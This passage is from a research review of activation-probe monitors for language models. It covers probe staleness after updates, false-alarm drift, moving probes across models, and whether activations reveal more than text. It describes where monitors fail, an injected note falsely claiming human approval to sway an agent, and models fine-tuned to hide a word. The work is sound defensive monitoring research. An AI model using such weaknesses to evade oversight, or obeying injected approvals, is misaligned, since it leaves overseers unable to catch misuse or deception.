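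The results are still useful for someone training many probes. Harmless traffic is plentiful, and probes for different harms can share most of it. Training 1,000 probes with ten harmful examples each would take 10,000 harmful examples instead of half a million.

### When the model changes

A probe is tied to one model, so any update to that model can affect it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* treats probes that go stale after an update as a separate problem. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied this problem by training linear probes on two small open models, updating the models in 12 ways, and testing the unchanged probes. This gave 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update.

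Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a drop that large in 43 percent of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54 percent. About one in seven probes had an AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. These rates average over six layers, including some that a developer might never choose.

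A newly trained probe typically recovered 98 percent of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan also found a way to repair old probes without labels, by running the same texts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In a further test, this repaired all 111 stale cases by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. For harmful requests and personal information, the AUROC returned almost exactly to its old level.

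A good AUROC after an update doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless texts cross the threshold. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 1 percent of them. Raising all scores by 1.3 standard deviations then increases the false positive rate to 15 percent without changing the AUROC.

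*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports almost exactly this in one case. Shire and Kim made 18 comparisons across 16 public model updates, with thresholds set for 1 percent false positives. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, which would mean about 141,000 extra false alarms per million harmless exchanges. Yet no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

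Fixing this problem takes little compute. The developer keeps a set of harmless texts, runs them through the updated model, and resets the threshold. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. One pass over the texts can reset every probe's threshold. Checking recall is harder because it takes labelled harmful examples for each probe. Duan's repair doesn't remove the need to reset thresholds. When Shire and Kim tried that kind of map, one common version left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

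Retraining a probe after a model update can improve it even if the old probe still works. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new truthfulness probes on successive versions of the open OLMo-3 models. With the same number of labels, the probes had lower error after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Moving to a different model

When a developer switches to an entirely new model, the old probe weights no longer work. Standard probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance level, even though the two models have activations of the same length. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) instead represent each text by how similar its activations are to those of several hundred fixed reference texts. With 600 reference texts, every model produces 600 similarity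 scores in the same order, so a probe trained on one model can run on another.

On two sets of conversations labelled safe or unsafe, probes moved this way had AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes of the same design trained on the target model. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they scored 0.575 and 0.669, though the first figure is noisy because so few of the model's responses were unsafe. A probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct also failed on GPT-OSS, scoring 0.524, while one trained on that model scored 0.785. The developer would need labels from the new model to discover such a failure.

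In this study, the safety labels came from Llama Guard 3, a text classifier. When a classifier can supply the labels, a developer can use it to label the new model's responses and train a new probe on them. Moving a probe to a new model without labels is more valuable when labeling requires experts or when real cases are rare.

A text classifier avoids most of this work. An input classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model answers it, so its threshold stays valid as long as the traffic doesn't change. An output classifier keeps working when the activations change, but it still needs rechecking because a new model may write longer answers or use a different style. GateWatch takes the most work, since it needs both new rules and a trained SAE for the guarded model.

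Many companies can't probe the model they use because they pay for access to a closed model that returns only text. Only the model's developer can run probes on its activations. A company can still run its own text classifier on the model's inputs and outputs, and keep using that classifier if it changes supplier. It could also pass the text through an open model and probe that, as AgentDecept did, but running a second model would lose the usual compute savings.

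## Whether a probe sees more than a text classifier can

Developers have two reasons to read activations. First, a probe needs little extra compute because it reuses what the guarded model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues describe this reuse as central to proposals for misuse classifiers that need little compute. Second, activations may contain information that the text doesn't.

The main argument for using probes against misuse is that they need less compute than text classifiers. A request for a nerve agent is usually recognisable from its text, so a probe that detects nothing beyond the text is still worth running if it needs far less compute. The hope of catching deception depends on probes detecting information that the text doesn't reveal. A probe that picks up only what a careful reader could notice would reduce the compute needed for lie detection, but it wouldn't catch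 the lies that such a reader misses.

Several results seem to favour the second argument, but none isolates the value of activations, because in each case the text-based method also differed from the probe in its training, the question it was given or the text it received. Anthropic's probe made different mistakes from its text classifiers, persona vectors picked out harmful training samples that a judge had missed, and the best probe in *Telling FIBS* beat every text monitor on one set of agent tasks.

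### What activations can add

A model's weights and the text it has processed together determine its activations, so the activations contain no information beyond what is in those two combined. But they can show what this particular model did with the text, such as whether it recognised a name or how close it came to giving a different answer, which someone with only the text would have to guess.

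The clearest examples are models that withhold information stored in their weights. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers decoded a particular word from the activations of models fine-tuned not to reveal it, even though the word did not appear in the models' text.

### A model rereading its own transcript

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced a behaviour, or whether activations from a second reading of the transcript are enough.

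In their main task, a model judges whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The researchers ran each case with and without the hint, and kept only those where the model gave the hinted answer when the hint was present. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The text provides little evidence of this, because every case contains a post, a hint and a matching answer, and the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

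In a second task, an agent decides whether to accept a proposed code change. An injected note claims that a human has already approved the change and tells the agent to accept it. The monitor predicts whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. The researchers could use only their two smaller models here, because the larger ones accepted almost everything or rejected almost everything.

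They then altered each transcript in three ways and ran each version through the same model again. The first version added a system prompt describing the conversation as a replay. The second kept the wording but put the whole conversation into a single user message. In the third, GPT-5.4 nano reworded the Reddit post. The researchers trained a separate monitor on the activations from each version to predict what had happened in the original run.

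The researchers obtained even the "original" activations by feeding the exact tokens through the model again. In a check on one model, monitors trained on these replayed activations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live ones.

### Why they used adapters

If a linear probe did worse on a reformatted transcript, the researchers couldn't tell whether the information had disappeared or had moved to a layer or token the probe didn't cover. They wanted a monitor that could use everything the model had computed.

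They therefore trained small LoRA adapters and switched them on only after the conversation had ended. At that point they appended a question, "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", and the adapted model answered yes or no. While processing the question, the model could draw on stored attention keys and values from every layer and token of the conversation. Where the original model multiplies an input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model computes

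$$h' = Wh + \frac{\alpha}{R}\,B(Ah)$$

The researchers set the scale $\alpha$ and the rank $R$ to 1. At rank 1, $Ah$ is a single weighted sum, as in a linear probe, and $B$ is the direction in which the adapter writes that sum back into the model. Each adapter is therefore a tiny probe whose result the rest of the model can use. Raising the rank to 8 improved all the monitors slightly, but their relative performance stayed similar.

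To confirm that such monitors can detect something that isn't in the text, the researchers sometimes added a random vector to the model's activations and sometimes subtracted it. The monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

Like Anthropic's suffix probe, this kind of monitor needs more compute than a plain linear probe.

### How much the original activations helped

The table gives the AUROC of each method. The first four columns of results are for the Reddit task and the last two for the agent task.

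| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-14B, agent | Gemma 4 12B, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| System prompt added | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
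| Model asked, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

On the Reddit task, the original activations gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for reformatted text and 0.87 to 0.91 for paraphrases. Across both tasks, the gain over the best altered version was 0.004 to 0.014. The largest gain, on Qwen3-32B, reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs from a little over 4 percent to about 3 percent.

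The gain is small but fairly consistent. The original activations had the higher average in all 18 comparisons with altered versions, and in 16 the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. These intervals are probably too narrow, since they come from five reshuffles of the same examples. Oldfield and colleagues don't report recall at a low false positive rate, where the gain could be larger.

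The versions that keep the exact wording are the better test of what the original activations add, and there they added very little. The much larger drop for paraphrases isn't a fair measure, because rewording a post can change how the model would have judged it without the hint, and in 14 to 16 percent of the Reddit examples it changed the correct label. A text classifier that received only the paraphrase would have the same handicap.

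The answer margin needs no trained monitor. It compares the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers in the original run:

$$\text{margin} = \log p(\text{other answer}) - \log p(\text{hinted answer})$$

A model that gave the hinted answer a probability of 55 percent has a margin of −0.2, while one that gave it 99 percent has a margin of −4.6. The first model is more likely to have answered differently without the hint. On the Reddit task, the margin alone scored 0.92 to 0.96. It was nearly useless for Qwen3-14B as an agent. For Gemma, it scored slightly higher than the trained monitor, but the difference was within the margin of error. Oldfield and colleagues suspect that the Gemma monitor had too few training examples.

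### When wording changes the answer

The original activations helped more on the examples where paraphrasing had changed the label. Every monitor received the original wording here, so the paraphrase itself put none at a disadvantage. All the methods did worse on these examples than on the rest, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower. The monitors trained on original activations had the highest average on every model, often by a comparatively large amount.

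These are probably close calls, where small details of the computation determine the answer. If so, a second reading in a slightly different context could lose those details. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, and each test set contained only about 130 to 170 such Reddit examples.

The benefit also appears when the model has not processed the hint. In a test on Qwen3-14B, monitors used only the run without the hint to predict whether adding it would change the answer. Monitors using the original activations again did best.

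The results suggest that saved transcripts keep most of their value for monitoring. A developer who thinks of a new question later can run old conversations through the same model and train a monitor on the resulting activations. This takes another pass over the text, so it loses the probe's savings in compute.

The study compares original activations with recomputed ones and includes no separate text classifier. Every altered version still went through the model that had produced the behaviour, so each monitor benefited from that model's weights. The results therefore don't show that a small outside classifier would do as well. The models also had no reason to hide what had influenced them, so the tasks provide little evidence about deliberate deception.

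### Predictions from another model

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the two kinds of probe generally worked about equally well.

One reason is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models in the study were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. A probe that detected only whether Llama could answer a factual question correctly would therefore also be a good predictor of whether Qwen could.

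Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions but none on mathematics, perhaps because mathematical difficulty depends more on the problem than on what a model has memorised.

The factual advantage has little practical use so far. In the results that include a fourth, larger model, the reported gains imply that the better probes averaged an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on these questions, close to guessing. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage because the target was wrong whenever the other model was right. Any sign that the other model was right therefore pointed to the wrong answer about the target.

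In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the comparison missing from Oldfield and colleagues' study. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples to predict how changes to a prompt would affect Qwen's behaviour. They also trained both models to predict Llama's behaviour. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did.

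The researchers also tested a version of Qwen kept close to its original behaviour, in case training had removed the self-predictor's advantage by changing what the model computes. This version did no better. Earlier work with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on the narrower question of whether a hint had mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it needs more training data to appear on broader tasks. Their outside predictor was also as large as the model it predicted, so using it to match a probe would save no compute.

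### Descriptions of activations

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that translate activations into words help explain ordinary mistakes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

A separate model had to predict whether a given edit would change Gemma's behaviour. It worked either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools: an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them, or a sparse autoencoder. The AUROCs were:

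| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they named the feature as the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it was. They also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had one.

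This is weaker evidence against probes than against general-purpose descriptions, because Oldfield and colleagues trained each monitor on thousands of labelled answers to one question, while these tools had no training on the question they were tested on. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that activation methods can still complement written reasoning by identifying the internal representations through which a change takes effect.

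Good results for such tools can also be misleading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated tests from earlier research, with questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better of two description methods averaged 64 percent accuracy, the same as the model given only the text. On a Ministral model, the text alone did better, with 68 percent against 61.

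Li and colleagues could also reconstruct much of the input text from the activations, so a description method may do well just by recovering the prompt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, cite the same problem as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate. When Li and colleagues taught a model made-up facts about made-up people, neither description method recovered any of them. The describing model didn't know the facts and apparently couldn't get them from the activations.

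A linear probe has no general knowledge, but it too can score well by picking up information in the prompt. A text baseline can reveal this only if it is given all the text that the model had. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did only modestly better than a word-frequency classifier before a model had reasoned about its decision, but much better afterwards. The classifier was given only the prompt, so the later gap may come from the written reasoning.

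The description tools had done well in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted secret stands out. If a model's activations keep representing a word that appears nowhere in the conversation, an investigator has an obvious lead. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something already in the prompt, and it is hard to work out which part mattered. Success at exposing planted secrets may therefore not carry over to deception that arises in ordinary training.
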